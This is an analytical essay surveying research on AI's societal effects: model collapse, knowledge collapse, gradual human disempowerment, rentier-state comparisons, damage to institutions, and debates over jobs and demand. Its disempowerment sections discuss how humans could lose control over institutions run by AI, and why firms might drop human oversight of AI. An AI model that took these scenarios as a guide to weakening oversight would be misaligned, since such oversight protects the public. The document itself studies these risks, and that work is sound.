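New signals could replace the old ones. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, shows that a limit on submissions makes authors choose their best work, so editors can infer something from the choice. A fee also discourages weak papers, but it can exclude some authors entirely. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, points out that waiting already deters submissions as a fee would, and that a fee at one journal may simply send papers to another. A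 fee reduces total reviewing work only if authors give up, try fewer journals or choose journals that ask for fewer reports.

Lovén prefers signals that a machine cannot fake with fluent text, such as a statement that someone has rerun the analysis and obtained the same result. Employers can similarly give applicants a supervised work trial. But Vaccari finds that being able to run more trials can leave employers knowing less about applicants, because the AI supplier may respond by changing its product and prices to serve weaker applicants instead of stronger ones.

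### Answers that bypass their sources

Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares AI companies to the landowners who turned England's common land into private property between about 1600 and 1800. Williams worries about the people who add to shared knowledge and check what others add, rather than about the knowledge itself, which reading does not use up the way grazing uses up a pasture. AI companies profit from these people's work and return little to them, while AI-generated submissions give them more to sort through.

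A news site pays its reporters partly from ads that visitors see, and a programmer may answer strangers' questions on a forum because other programmers notice. When an AI system gives the answer directly, the user saves time, but the site loses a visit and the programmer loses an audience. As with the canal and the local newspaper, whether that is a social loss depends on whether others were benefiting without paying. Those others include the developers of later AI systems, which are trained on the site's text. AI companies need such text, but a company that paid for it by itself would also help rivals that train on the same public pages.

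### Model collapse

If human sources shrink, AI developers may rely more on text that AI has written. This can lead to model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose accuracy and variety. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that indiscriminate training on such output causes irreversible defects, beginning with the loss of rare material. For example, if a fact appears in one of every thousand human documents, a random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 37% chance of leaving it out. If a model is trained on a sample without the fact, and the next model is trained only on the first model's output, the next model can't learn the fact either.

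According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), model collapse is inevitable when AI text completely replaces human text, but developers can prevent it by keeping enough human data in each round of training. Papers differ on how much is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a mathematical result in which even 1% real data changes the outcome, while *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Both results can be true, since a model may stop improving without getting steadily worse.

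Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, ask what happens when people keep choosing AI for good private reasons. In their model, people work in pairs, and each person's work benefits both partners equally. When both work, each receives a total benefit of b. The effort of working unaided reduces a person's payoff by 2, and using AI reduces it by 1.5. AI work is as good as human work at first, but it gets worse as more people use AI, because its output enters the training data of later models.

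For example, a task might have b = 4.5, with the value of AI work falling by 2 if everyone used AI. The first person to switch to AI saves 0.5 in effort and loses nothing in quality, so others follow. Once half the population has switched, the value of AI work has dropped to 3.5. A user bears half of that drop, or 0.5, which cancels the saving in effort, so nobody else switches. Each person now gets the same net return from their own work as before AI arrived, but half of all partners contribute less, so average welfare falls from 2.5 to 2.25. The same reasoning applies whenever some people still find it worthwhile to work by hand, and Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always reduces welfare in that case.

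The table shows the change in average welfare for the values they use as illustrations.

| | AI's value would fall by 0.4 if everyone used it | AI's value would fall by 2 if everyone used it |
|---|---|---|
| Task that people would not do unaided (b = 3.5) | +1.6 | +0.375 |
| Task that people would do unaided (b = 4.5) | +0.1 | −0.25 |

AI is clearly beneficial for chores that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing recordings. The danger is in using it for work that people already do willingly and that becomes training data, such as fiction, journalism and research. People who rely on AI for transcription may start using it for writing out of habit, and use it more for writing than they would if writing were its only use.

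These results depend on the assumption that AI's work is never better than a person's and gets worse as use spreads. Developers can filter their training data, or keep an older version of an AI system in service if a new one does worse, though the older version would gradually become outdated. If they prevent most of the decline, the model predicts a gain even for writing.

### Knowledge collapse

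Shared knowledge could also shrink even if AI works perfectly well. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) separate general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. They assume that knowledge of a case is useless without general knowledge, and that people acquire both through the same effort but are rewarded only for the case in front of them. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare fault wants a working system, and any lesson for other engineers is a by-product.

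AI in the basic model gives advice about particular cases and adds nothing to general knowledge. As the advice improves, people put less effort into working things out, so they produce fewer of these by-products. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the current stock of it, C is what people add, and Σ² is the speed of change, the next period's stock is

1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + C))

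Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and people add 5 units of general knowledge each period. The stock then holds steady at 5. If AI advice reduces the additions to 2, the stock falls towards about 3.6. It may fall further, because less general knowledge makes studying a case less rewarding, so people study even less.

Shared knowledge can fall all the way to zero if effort responds strongly enough to reward. The critical elasticity is 4, meaning that a 10% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by about a third. Below 4, any community with some knowledge recovers to a stable positive stock, although better AI makes that stock smaller. Above 4, a community that starts with too little knowledge loses all of it, and once AI advice passes a certain level of accuracy, even a knowledgeable community does. Whether the elasticity is above or below 4, welfare peaks at some level of AI accuracy and falls beyond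 it, under a technical condition on how much people know about their own cases beforehand.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has estimated the elasticity that the collapse depends on. Professional standards and curiosity may keep people learning even when AI could do the immediate job. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and add more to general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticizes the model for treating everyone as alike and leaving out overlapping generations. Even a small group who went on learning and sharing regardless of AI would keep the stock of general knowledge above zero.

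Kallel and El Louadi also question the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can create it in fields where a machine can check the result, such as games and formal proofs. When they add a steady flow of such discoveries to the model, knowledge no longer falls to zero, though better case-by-case advice still reduces it. They also let AI improve the pooling of what people learn. If pooling improves fast enough relative to the advice, their proof that knowledge eventually vanishes no longer applies.

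Paying sources would solve only part of the problem. A licence fee can replace a publisher's lost advertising income, but a fee for old articles does not by itself give the publisher a reason to commission new ones, and it does nothing for a volunteer who wanted recognition. The by-products in the knowledge-collapse model are even harder to pay for, because each person's contribution is too small to price. Acemoglu and colleagues find that deliberately making AI advice less accurate could help, but Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible. Both groups favour better ways of pooling what people learn, which always raises welfare in the basic model. But the design of the pool matters. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that AI systems trained on local or specialized sources reliably improve what a community learns, while replacing them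 with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

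## The view that replacing people weakens the institutions that serve them

In the knowledge-collapse model, people add to shared knowledge while trying to solve their own problems. People may similarly keep institutions responsive without intending to. A nurse works to earn a living, but a government that needs nurses and their taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. If AI did the work and brought in the revenue, that reason would weaken.

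Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government in this way, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Hartzog and Silbey (2026), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue separately that using AI damages courts, universities and newspapers from within. Suppose a tax office replaces its staff with AI that answers every query correctly. Hartzog and Silbey would expect the office to get worse at its job over time. Kulveit and colleagues would worry even if the office kept doing its job well, because the government running it might no longer depend on the people it taxes.

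### Influence through votes and influence through work

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit control. People exercise explicit control when they deliberately steer an institution, for example by voting or boycotting a company. Implicit control comes from an institution's reliance on people. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses need people as workers and as customers. A café supplies coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and an official can refuse an order or make an exception in a hard case.

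Implicit control is easy to overlook because no society has yet had to do without it. Some explicit control also depends on implicit control. A strike, for example, works only if the employer cannot easily operate without the strikers.

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's wishes fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
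2. They do so partly because people steer them explicitly, and partly because they rely on human labour and thought.
3. If they rely on people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where an institution already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Economies, governments and cultures influence one another, so a loss of control in one can cause losses in the others.
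6. If all of them drift far enough, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and might not even be able to secure their own survival.

The sixth claim requires far more to go wrong than the third. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power from an absolute one. In the relative case, people might be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or how the government acts. In the absolute case, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people struggle to afford necessities. Growth could look healthy in both cases, so the usual economic statistics might not show the problem.

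### A government that stops living on wages

A government's budget illustrates the argument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government taxes wages and profits at 30%. Spending $1 million on a training college raises the graduates' lifetime wages by $5 million, so the government gets back $1.5 million. Then AI takes over much of the work the graduates would have done, and the college raises their wages by only $1 million, so the government gets back $300,000. Spending the same $1 million on a power line to a data centre might raise AI profits by $5 million and bring in $1.5 million. The finance ministry would have a reason to move the money even if everyone there cared about students.

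In the economy, replacing workers with AI leaves households with less to spend and less bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues expect this shift to reinforce itself. Employers and students may invest less in training for jobs they expect AI to take, so human skills could decline before AI is good enough to replace them. Employers also pay social security contributions for their workers and must obey minimum wage and safety laws, but they face few equivalent costs when they use AI.

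Kulveit and colleagues count beliefs and everyday practices as culture, along with art and media. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, and ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. That limit weakens if AI systems write and pass on much of what circulates. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. In the budget example, citizens might ask an AI system whether to fund the college or the power line, and the company that supplies the system would profit from the power line.

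The government depends less on its citizens. It needs fewer of them as taxpayers, and if AI does the work of police officers and clerks, the government needs fewer citizens to carry out its orders. Elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to draft laws and even to tell them what the existing law is.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would only shift the burden to the government. Citizens who once funded the government would depend on it for their living, just as it lost other reasons to listen to them. Similarly, if people asked the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, it would gain more power over what they read. Economic power can also buy political and cultural influence, as when tobacco companies used their profits to sway lawmakers and public attitudes. These examples show only that one institution may fail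 to correct another. Governments eventually restricted smoking while the tobacco industry was still rich.

### Why firms that keep people in charge may lose ground

Managers could try to preserve human influence by checking what AI does. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms with strict human oversight will fall behind firms that give AI more control, because AI will make decisions faster than people and eventually make better ones.

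Strict oversight can put a company at a competitive disadvantage even when it benefits society overall. Suppose a freight company uses AI to make 1,000 bookings a day, and managers spend three minutes checking each one. At $50 an hour, the 50 hours of daily checks cost $2,500. They prevent mistakes that would cost the company $1,000 a day and its customers and drivers another $3,000. The checks prevent more harm than they cost, but the company gains $1,500 a day by dropping them, which it can use to undercut rivals that keep them. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would keep the checks. Companies therefore have the most reason to cut oversight where mistakes mainly hurt outsiders.

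*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a similar pressure moving up through a company, caused by AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their scenario, companies first hire fewer junior staff, then dismiss those who remain, and later find that AI does the office work better without senior managers involved. In the last stage, a few boards decide that AI can run the company better than its top executives. Drago and Laine call this stage their most speculative, and they list obstacles that could delay the whole process, including regulation, unions and doubtful investors.

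Countries face a similar choice. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may lose economic and military power to countries that do not. If so, a government could not solve the problem alone, even if it understood the problem well.

### The comparison with oil states

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government's income comes largely from a resource such as oil rather than from its people's work. Many such countries suffer from a "resource curse", in which natural wealth goes along with poor government, because rulers who can sell oil have less reason to invest in their people. Drago and Laine argue that AGI would have the same effect in every country. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government that gained nothing from an educated workforce would have less reason to fund schools.

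They give these figures for government revenue:

| Country or group | Source of revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Average of OECD members, 2022 | Corporate taxes | 11.5% |
| Norway | Oil | About 30% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Mining | About a third |
| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 75% |

Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will have taken hold when rich countries' budgets look more like those of the three resource producers. But Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo get almost the same share of their revenue from resources, and Norway is one of the best-governed countries, with an oil fund that holds more than $300,000 per citizen. A government's budget can therefore show that it has become less dependent on its people, but not how it will treat them.

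Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that his country already had a stable democracy, honest officials, working courts and an active press when it discovered oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil but that those with relatively strong democracies did not. Drago and Laine take this as a warning, because few countries are as well governed as Norway and global freedom had declined for 19 years in a row by 2024. The study also supports a more hopeful reading, because many of the countries adopting AI fastest were democracies long before it arrived, so they resemble Norway more than they resemble a typical oil state.

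Autocracies have sometimes shared their wealth too. A 2023 study by Eibl and Hertog, which Drago and Laine also cite, found that credible threats of revolt led rulers to build welfare states, as in most of the Gulf monarchies and especially Oman. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from the effects of AGI, because rulers who give way under threat can return to repression later, and with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones they might have no revolt to fear. They add that Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop industries that employ people because oil runs out, whereas AGI would not.

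An oil field cannot move abroad, but an AI company may be able to shift its profits to a country with lower taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to collect much of the new wealth by charging every other business for access. This could help citizens if a government needed their votes to tax companies that rivalled it in power, or hurt them if the government gave up and competed for the companies' favour.

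### Whether people would lose political power as well as work

The weakest step in both accounts is the inference from lost economic power to lost political power. Workers who are no longer needed lose their wages and their ability to strike, but they keep their votes, which count the same whether or not they pay income tax. People can also have political influence without being economically useful. Retired people earn no wages, yet politicians in many democracies compete for their support and spend heavily on their pensions.

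A whole electorate in that position might be different. Retired people live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and the government still depends on those workers. No modern democracy has had a majority of adults who could not earn a living from work. Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, rely on historical comparisons for this step and offer no direct evidence.

The two accounts describe two ways people could lose power. The first is through the government's incentives. A government gains less from healthy, educated citizens if AI supplies its revenue, but in a working democracy it still loses office if it neglects them. Norway's example suggests that a change in revenue does not by itself remove this check.

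The second is through enforcement, and it is more dangerous. An election removes a government only if judges, officials and soldiers act on the result. A leader who tried to ignore a defeat today would need thousands of people to cooperate, and many might refuse. Others could strike until the country became ungovernable. If AI did the work of the police, the army and the civil service, the leader would need far fewer people to cooperate, and strikes would have little effect. Norway's experience doesn't bear on this danger, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and clerks.

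Job losses alone therefore seem unlikely to take political power away from voters in an established democracy, but job losses combined with automated policing and administration could. If wages shrink first, voters will still have time to limit how the state uses AI, whereas if security forces automate first, voters may discover that they have lost their influence only when they try to use it. The argument is much stronger in countries without free elections, because people there have little explicit control to fall back on.

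Voters could also keep the power to dismiss a government but lose influence over everything else. Unions would have fewer members and less money, while AI companies could spend more on lobbying and campaigns. This would be a relative loss of power in Kulveit and colleagues' sense. It requires much weaker assumptions than a scenario in which the government ignores elections, and it would be harder to notice.

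### Whether people would resist

A gradual loss of power gives people time to react. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe almost unopposed. In their account, each change tends to strengthen the next. Jedlička argues that real societies also produce reactions that slow or reverse a change, and that people act on what they expect as well as what has happened. Fear of advanced AI might therefore cause a political upheaval before such AI exists, and that upheaval could stop it from being built. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

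People have often resisted machines. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI during its 2023 strike. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier displaced workers. People might also resist AI in their private lives if they felt it limited their freedom to choose.

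The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether governments, markets and culture will keep one another in check, and they explain why they expect this to fail. They also discuss protest, but assume that governments with advanced AI could predict and suppress it.

Jedlička's examples also depend on the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. The writers could strike because studios needed scripts. The Luddites had less leverage, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Organized resistance therefore looks most promising early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting. The examples give reason to doubt that people would lose influence smoothly, but less reason to expect late resistance to work.

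Jedlička is more persuasive about differences between countries. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global, permanent loss of power. Jedlička expects worker protections and social insurance to soften the shock in the European Union, and the Communist Party's control over the economy to put China on another path. Tight party control could slow the replacement of workers, though it is also the kind of state power that Kulveit and colleagues fear AI would strengthen. Their general answer to national differences is that competition would punish the more cautious countries.

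Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. A failed revolt might strengthen those in power for decades, and events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out. Jedlička describes additional possible futures but does not estimate how likely each one is.

### How AI might damage institutions from within

Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, examine what happens inside an institution when its members use AI. They define an institution as the shared rules and values of a field such as law or journalism, and distinguish it from the organizations, such as individual courts and newspapers, that put those rules into practice. They argue that AI weakens institutions even when people use it exactly as intended, because its design encourages some habits and discourages others, much as a mug's shape invites people to lift it. They identify three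 effects.

**AI wears away expertise.** Employees pass on know-how that no manual contains to their successors, who adapt it to new conditions. In a benefits office, for example, a departing caseworker might explain which form confuses elderly applicants and which doctor's letters arrive late. If AI replaces the caseworker, there is no successor to tell. Hartzog and Silbey argue that when the AI is right, staff get less practice and their skills fade, and that when it is wrong, somebody has to find and fix the mistakes.

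This shows that AI does harm in both cases, but not that the harm exceeds the benefits. An office could also record its know-how for the AI and new staff to use. Experiments are needed to find out how far people lose the skills needed to check AI. The incentive problem is clearer. A manager who replaces experienced staff can show a saving in this year's budget, while the public bears the loss of know-how over many years.

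**AI cuts decision-making short.** Suppose an insurance company uses an AI filter to choose which medical bills to pay. A patient whose bill is rejected may learn only that the treatment has become more expensive. Somebody chose the rule behind the rejection, but the patient can't see it, and neither patient nor staff can argue about whether it is fair. Hartzog and Silbey also imagine a taxpayer who receives a demand for $100,000 in back taxes because a new AI system found the debt. The government can't say exactly how the system reached the figure, but assumes the figure is correct. They object that nobody can hold the government to account for a demand it can't explain, or tell whether it would treat similar taxpayers alike.

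People inside an institution can also refuse to go along with a decision. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, disobeyed orders by not reporting an attack to his superiors, and the alarm turned out to be false. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI has no career or life to risk and no authority of its own, so it cannot show this kind of moral courage.

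Their tax example is an objection to decisions made without reasons, and human officials make those too. A program that compares a tax return with an employer's records can show every step of its calculation, and the law can require it to. More complex AI is a harder case, because it may write a convincing explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Petrov's case supports keeping a person in a position to say no, but he was exceptional, and an institution can't count on its staff to be that brave.

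Hartzog and Silbey acknowledge proposals for using AI more carefully, such as Schmitz and Bryson's, which would allow it in public agencies only if named people remain responsible, staff can check that it works, and it does not make the agency less legitimate. Hartzog and Silbey reply that such safeguards tend to weaken wherever people are under pressure to save money or finish quickly. Their argument is close to Kulveit and colleagues' point about competition, but it also applies to agencies without competitors.

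Institutions depend on colleagues who trust one another and can disagree without falling out. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI isolates people, because time spent with an agreeable AI system replaces some of the contact that builds this trust. They cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes little sense or creates more work than it saves. Of the workers who had received it, 54% saw the sender as less creative, 50% as less capable and 42% as less trustworthy.

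The survey shows that poor AI work can damage relationships between colleagues, but careless work done without AI would probably damage them too. The survey also has no findings on good AI work, which might make colleagues easier to rely on. Timing is a problem for the wider claim about isolation, because Hartzog and Silbey rely on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who found that Americans had been withdrawing from community life since the 1960s, long before AI could have been the cause.

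### Whether AI is worse than what it replaces

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Perlman argues that they should look at how badly institutions work now, and at when AI might improve them. They seem to compare AI with courts that explain their decisions and universities devoted to free inquiry, but real institutions often fall short of these ideals. The law professor Paul Horwitz, reviewing both papers for Jotwell, quotes Perlman's example of people who cannot afford a lawyer, for whom the alternative to imperfect help from AI is often no help at all.

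Whether replacing people with AI seems harmful can depend on what the AI is compared with. Suppose 1,000 people ask a legal aid office for help, its lawyers have time for 200, and AI gives adequate help to half the people who use it.

| How the office works | People who get adequate help |
|---|---|
| Lawyers only | 200 |
| AI only | 500 |
| Lawyers for 200 people and AI for the other 800 | 600 |

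An office that replaces its lawyers with AI does much better than it did before, but worse than if it had kept them and used AI too. A ban on AI would hurt people here, for the reason Perlman gives. The office should still employ lawyers, for the reason Hartzog and Silbey give, and because lawyers can notice the AI's mistakes and train their successors.

Hartzog and Silbey admit that many institutions were already fragile and ineffective. They claim only that adding AI makes these institutions weaker, not that removing it would repair them. To show this, they would need to compare similar institutions with and without AI, but their paper consists mainly of theory and examples of failure. Perlman's objection therefore undermines their prediction that AI is a "death sentence" more than their account of how it could do harm.

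Other readers have questioned how much of the harm comes from AI in general. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praised the paper but wanted "generative" in its title, because the criticism applies to current approaches, not to every possible kind of AI. That change would exclude the insurance filter, which need not use generative AI. In *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed the case for AI tools built for a particular institution instead of general-purpose ones. If a court could use a tool that showed the reasons for its output and left the decision to a judge, the damage would come from design choices that people can change.

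Horwitz agrees with Hartzog and Silbey that institutions depend on roles and rules that people respect, but thinks this respect was fading before AI. In 2020, for instance, The New York Times pushed out its opinion editor after complaints from reporters who, in Horwitz's view, had no say over the opinion pages. Horwitz thinks AI is speeding up this decline.

Horwitz also suggests that the two sides disagree about how to handle risk. Perlman wants to weigh the harms and benefits of each use of AI, whereas Hartzog and Silbey treat the possible loss as so large and permanent that precaution should come first. Weighing each use separately can miss the combined effect of many organizations making the same choice. Suppose ten courts each train their own clerks. If one court switched to AI and stopped training clerks, it could still hire experienced ones from the other nine, so a study of that court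 might find almost no harm. If all ten did the same, there would eventually be no experienced clerks left to hire. Cost-benefit analysis can include that loss, but only if somebody assesses the ten decisions together.

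## The view that these are ordinary costs of a useful technology

Video rental shops were common in 2005, but streaming wiped them out within a few years. Investors lost money, and some workers lost their careers. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman accepts that AI may do the same to other industries, but he cannot think of a case where such a collapse caused a general economic crisis. People who see AI's harms this way argue that buyers gain what ruined businesses lose, that new work follows automation, and that slow adoption gives everyone time to adjust. Some also argue that using AI too little is the greater danger.

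### When buyers gain what a business loses

A video shop's lost sales are a pecuniary externality, like the losses of Pigou's canal owners. Its customers left for something they liked better, and its staff and premises became available for other uses. The same argument defends AI well in many cases, but it has known exceptions.

People cannot insure themselves against most changes in their fortunes, so adding up the gains and losses in money does not settle whether a change did more good than harm. Suppose 100,000 customers each save 15 cents a year when a cheaper service replaces a shop, and the shop's assistant has to take a job that pays $12,000 a year less. The customers gain $15,000 in total, so the country comes out $3,000 ahead. If the assistant had been able to buy insurance, thousands of policyholders would have shared the loss and nobody would have suffered much. Instead, one household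 bears all of it, and $12,000 matters far more to that household than 15 cents does to a customer. This is mainly a reason to support the assistant's income, and it becomes a reason to slow automation only if governments fail to provide that support.

The defence also assumes that the winning technology paid for what it used. If the railway had beaten the canal by burning coal stolen from the canal company, its low price would not have shown that rail was the cheaper way to carry goods. Illustrators and journalists make a similar complaint about AI systems trained on their work without payment. But training does not use up a picture, so the harm comes later, if illustrators who lose their income stop drawing. This exception to the defence matters much less where people would have kept drawing or writing anyway.

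*The AI Layoff Trap* depends on the remaining exception, lost spending that nobody replaces. Krugman agrees that people who lose from AI will spend less. But if AI raises productivity a lot, prices fall and other people can afford to spend more, so he sees no reason for total spending to drop. Whether it does depends on how much each group changes its spending. If workers lose $100 and spend $90 less, while buyers and owners gain $100 and spend $70 more, total spending falls by $20 unless lower interest rates or more government spending make up the difference. Krugman thinks AI could cause a recession only if the losers were so deep in debt that they had to cut back much more than the winners added, and he saw no evidence of that.

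### The dispute over collapsing demand

Krugman was responding to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay that Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published on 22 February. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. Citrini Research called it "a scenario, not a prediction", but actual share prices fell the day after publication. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

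In the scenario, companies dismiss office workers and spend part of the savings on better AI, which lets them dismiss more. Those workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut costs in the same way. Falling sales would normally discourage investment and slow the process. Citrini Research gives an example of why this might not happen. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by $15 million, so it has a reason to buy more AI even when business is bad.

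But the $30 million that its workers lost is still somebody's income. The AI supplier gets $15 million, and the company keeps the other $15 million or passes it on to customers through lower prices. Frank Flight made this point in Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), two days after the essay appeared. Owners can spend their profits, invest them or pay them in tax. Flight also notes that in national accounts, output can rise only if consumption, investment, government spending or net exports rise. For demand to collapse lastingly, AI would have to be adopted much faster and replace almost all labour, governments would have to do nothing in response, new investment would have to be very low, and computing power would have to grow without limit.

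The accounting argument rules out one part of Citrini Research's scenario, in which measured output booms but the money never circulates. A slump is still possible, because the accounts also balance when output falls to match lower spending. AI would not have to replace almost everyone to cause one. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a small shift of income from workers to owners caused a slump when the central bank left the real interest rate unchanged. Flight's optimism is more justified if central banks respond and have room to cut rates.

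Debt could still change the outcome. Citrini Research imagines well-paid professionals with excellent credit records losing their jobs and struggling to repay their share of the country's $13 trillion in mortgages. This is close to the exception Krugman allows, but whether the exception applies depends on how many indebted professionals lose their incomes at about the same time. Neither Krugman nor Citrini Research estimates that number.

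Both firms have money at stake in how investors view AI. Citrini Research writes as an investor, and Citadel Securities is a market maker, which earns money by buying and selling securities.

### New work after old work disappears

In May 2026, David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy", according to *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). George accuses pessimists of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any job a machine does is lost to people. Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions of dollars in AI and could lose money if fear of unemployment led to regulation, but economists have criticized this fallacy for more than a century.

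American farming shows that the amount of work in an economy is not fixed. By George's figures, mechanization eliminated about a third of all US employment in the early twentieth century, while farm output nearly tripled. If the amount of work had been fixed, a third of the workforce would have remained idle. Instead, people moved into factories, offices, hospitals and eventually the software industry.

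Automation can create demand for labour in other parts of the economy by making goods cheaper. If a family earns $100 and spends $40 on food, and the price of food halves, the family can eat the same meals and have $20 more to spend on clothes or a visit to the doctor. That money helps pay people who make clothes or work in hospitals. Technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, which restores some of the demand for labour that automation removed. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. Programming is an example, since the job did not exist when tractors replaced farmhands.

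George also counts about 1 million bookkeeping jobs lost and about 1.5 million financial analyst jobs gained after the spreadsheet arrived. These totals do not show that the bookkeepers became analysts, or that the spreadsheet created all the new jobs. The farming figures also leave out how long the adjustment took. Programming jobs came too late for a farmhand who lost work in 1920, though a grandchild might have taken one.

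Automation can even increase employment in the occupation it affects. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers for the next twenty years. A hypothetical bank that cut its tellers from 20 to 13 per branch would employ 80 more tellers in total if it expanded from 100 branches to 160, but 50 fewer if it expanded to only 150. Something similar may have happened in radiology. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training new ones.

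### Why thinking machines might be different

In all these cases the machine did some tasks and people did the rest. A tractor pulled the plough, but a farmer decided what to plant. Earlier machines left most thinking to people, and most new jobs depended on that thinking. Citrini Research, who mention the cash machines only to argue that AI is different, write that "every new job, however, required a human to perform it". AI keeps improving at the tasks displaced workers would move into. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what role is left for brain power once machines replace it, as they replaced muscle power. The economist Anton Korinek told The New York Times that if companies build AGI, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy".

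This reply does not depend on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to do. People may always want more goods and services, but that demand creates jobs only where a person can do the work better or more cheaply than AI, or where customers insist on a person or the law requires one. New tasks appeared after earlier waves of automation because people still had abilities that machines lacked. If AI acquires those abilities, the historical record will be a much weaker guide to whether new jobs will appear.

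People might keep their jobs even if AI could do them better. Flight (2026) argues in *The Economics of Intelligence* that replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies use now, so the price of computing would rise, and companies would keep people wherever it cost more than wages. Flight adds that computing needs grow with the square of a task's complexity, so a task twice as complex needs four times as much computing power.

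A limit of this kind protects jobs better than it protects pay. In Citrini Research's scenario, an AI agent does the work of a $180,000-a-year product manager for $200 a month. The agent's price would have to rise 75-fold before the two cost the same. If it rose only tenfold, the manager could compete on cost only by accepting $24,000 a year. These prices are fictional, but the same reasoning applies whenever AI can fully replace a worker.

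The labour economist David Autor thinks AI could help restore middle-skill, middle-class work if people use it well, but calls this "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". Autor and colleagues earlier found that the new work technology creates has not always kept pace with the work it displaces. That is a reason for caution even without AGI.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adjust

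A capable AI system changes nothing in a hospital until someone builds it into a product and the hospital buys that product and reorganizes its work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call these steps invention, innovation and adoption. Each step has its own pace, and the economy changes only when organizations use the technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but gave people time to respond. In the world they describe, people spend more and more of their working time controlling AI.

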